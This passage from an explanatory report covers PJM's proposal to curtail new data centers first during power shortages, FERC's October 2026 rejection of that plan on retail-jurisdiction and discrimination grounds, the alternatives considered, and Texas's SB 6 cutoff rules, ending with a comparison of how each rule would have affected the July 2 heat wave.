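2. If reserves are still too low, PJM works out how many megawatts it needs from new large loads without their own supply.
3. It divides that amount among the zones in proportion to how much of this load each has.
4. States and utilities decide which customers cut back, and the utilities carry it out.
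5. If that isn't enough, PJM calls on paid demand response and continues through its existing steps.

Suppose PJM needs 1,000 MW, and one zone has 1,500 MW of new data centers without their own supply while another has 500 MW. The first zone would have to cut 750 MW and the second 250 MW. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026) emphasizes that PJM would cut only what the shortage required, so many data centers could keep running normally.

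PJM's public fact sheet, *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), presents the plan as protection for residential and existing customers during severe heat or cold. The American Public Power Association says utilities could "reduce or transfer" data centers' demand, and transferring it would often mean starting diesel generators. The plan moved data centers earlier in the order of power cuts but didn't require them to use backup power cleaner than diesel.

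Power Magazine reported that PJM proposed to pay data centers that cut back, at no more than half the penalty rate for suppliers that fail to deliver. A data center could accept less or nothing, and states would decide how to collect the money from retail customers. The payments partly answer the objection about firm service. From 2029, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for additional large loads that brought none of their own. But a data center that opened in 2027 or 2028 might apparently have paid for capacity and still been among the first to face cuts.

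### The votes and the positions

On June 30, the day Wright signed the backup-generation order, PJM's members rejected all 11 connect-and-manage proposals. The vote was advisory and did not limit what the board could file. Members also voted on 13 proposals for the one-time purchase and endorsed only one, a joint proposal from the utilities and the Data Center Coalition. Under that proposal, data centers would sign up for the new supply they wanted and pay more of the cost.

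The two groups agreed on buying more power but not on a compulsory order of cuts. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026), the industry and Virginia's utility regulator seemed keen to lead voluntary, state-run programs, with backup generators still an option. The center saw the retreat from compulsory cuts as one reason emergency diesel orders might become normal. Voluntary programs can work if the terms are attractive, but they are less dependable than a binding obligation.

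A group of state legislators wanted new data centers to cut back no later than customers in demand response programs. The legislators worried that customers called on too often would lose patience and leave the programs, which would raise costs. PJM largely adopted this position in its August plan, which has new data centers cut back before paid demand response is used.

State regulators were more concerned with who had the authority. PJM recognized that it might not have the power to choose among retail customers, but it warned that if states did nothing, residential customers "may be disproportionately impacted by costs and manual load shed directives." FERC chair Laura Swett took the unusual step of having PJM poll its members on the question of authority, the issue that later defeated the plan.

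### Why regulators rejected it

PJM asked for a decision by October 12. On October 9, FERC rejected the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity but accepted the definition of a large load and the registry, according to a law firm's summary, Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). The definition was the less controversial part, since FERC (2026) had suggested a 50 MW threshold in June.

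Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates wholesale power and transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. Most data centers buy their power as retail customers. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) quotes FERC's finding that parts of PJM's plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." The plan left the final choice of customers to states and utilities, but this did not save it, because PJM had already decided which group they would have to choose from.

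FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The plan's obvious weak point is that it treats new and existing customers differently. A data center that opened in May 2027 would keep its place, while an identical one next door that opened in July could face cuts. PJM could defend this by pointing out that the existing site had connected under the old rules, but the two sites look the same to a household during a power shortage.

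Wright's emergency order avoided this problem because section 202(c) gives the Energy Secretary emergency powers that PJM lacks under its ordinary market rules. FERC's rejection of PJM's plan leaves the usual sequence of cuts "largely in the hands of states," according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state could require new data centers to accept cuts as a condition of service, but the 13 states and Washington, D.C., that PJM serves may well write different rules for a shortage they share.

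Michael Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomed the decision. He argued that deciding who goes without power does not create more of it. He praised Google's October 6 deal to buy 890 MW from upgrades to existing nuclear plants, noting that no rule had required it. But the interim service, which would have let new capacity protect a data center from cuts, was still awaiting a decision that day. Google might have made the deal without the threat of cuts, but the timing makes it weak evidence that the threat was unnecessary.

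PJM can file a revised plan. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that on November 16 PJM instead proposed a single one-year review of requests from new large loads and new power plants, while other grid operators focused on flexible demand and on customers bringing their own supply. Reviewing both kinds of request together could help match new data centers with new supply, but it wouldn't determine whose power utilities cut first.

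### Waiting in line or accepting cuts

In its complaint, the market monitor had proposed a simpler rule, under which large loads would "wait to interconnect," in the words of OPSI (2025), the organization of state utility regulators in PJM's region. Nobody would then have to decide whether a new data center or a home should lose power first. But the rule would delay companies that would gladly accept a few interruptions a year to connect sooner. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, saying it was already considering the same issues in other cases, RTO Insider reported.

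FERC has preferred to let data centers choose. In remarks on its June 18 orders, Rosner (2026) supported non-firm service, which can be cut, for data centers beside power plants across the country's regional grids and for other large users willing to limit what they draw. A company that accepts cuts can connect faster and pay less. This is probably fairest to the companies, since each one knows the terms before it builds. Giving companies this choice does little for households if most can afford firm service.

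### The Texas law

Unlike PJM's manual, Texas law requires electricity users of 75 MW or more that connect after December 31, 2025, to have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator orders load shedding. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. Critical industrial sites and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

The law also lets the Texas grid operator direct large users covered by the new connection standards to run their backup generators or cut their demand during an emergency, once the operator has used nearly all the other services it can buy. A separate program will pay large users who volunteer to reduce demand when the operator expects an emergency.

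In the early steps, Texas is therefore no closer to what the critics want. Its compulsory measures come late, and a household could still get a request to save power while a data center ran normally. The main advantage is enforcement. If a new data center doesn't reduce its demand, the utility can reduce it from a control room, so the 15-minute chain of phone calls matters less.

### The rules applied to July 2

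None of these rules would have put an existing data center on its generators before households faced an appeal.

| Rule | Status | Covers existing data centers? | Likely effect on July 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's interim service | FERC rejected it | No | None |
| The market monitor's waiting rule | FERC denied it | No | Lower demand, if it had started early enough |
| Non-firm service | Voluntary, with PJM's full version proposed for 2029 | Not automatically | Little or none |
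| Texas's cutoff requirement | Law in Texas | No | None, since utilities shed no load |
| Wright's backup-generation order | Expired July 7 | Yes | PJM issued a warning but stopped there |

The monitor's rule might have made the biggest difference, but only if it had started early. PJM's average load grew by about 2,060 MW in the year before the heat wave. If data centers accounted for all of that growth and the rule had kept them waiting since mid-2025, PJM would have had roughly 2,000 MW less demand to meet on July 2, or about a third of the demand response it called on that day.

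The interim service could have mattered more if PJM had applied it to every data center and started it before the summer. With 4,000 MW of data centers cutting back first, PJM might have needed only about 2,100 MW of demand response instead of 6,100 MW. Most of the benefit would have gone to businesses that were being paid to be available to cut their power use. Households would have benefited if the data centers' cutbacks had kept PJM out of EEA 2, the stage at which it normally asks the public to use less power.
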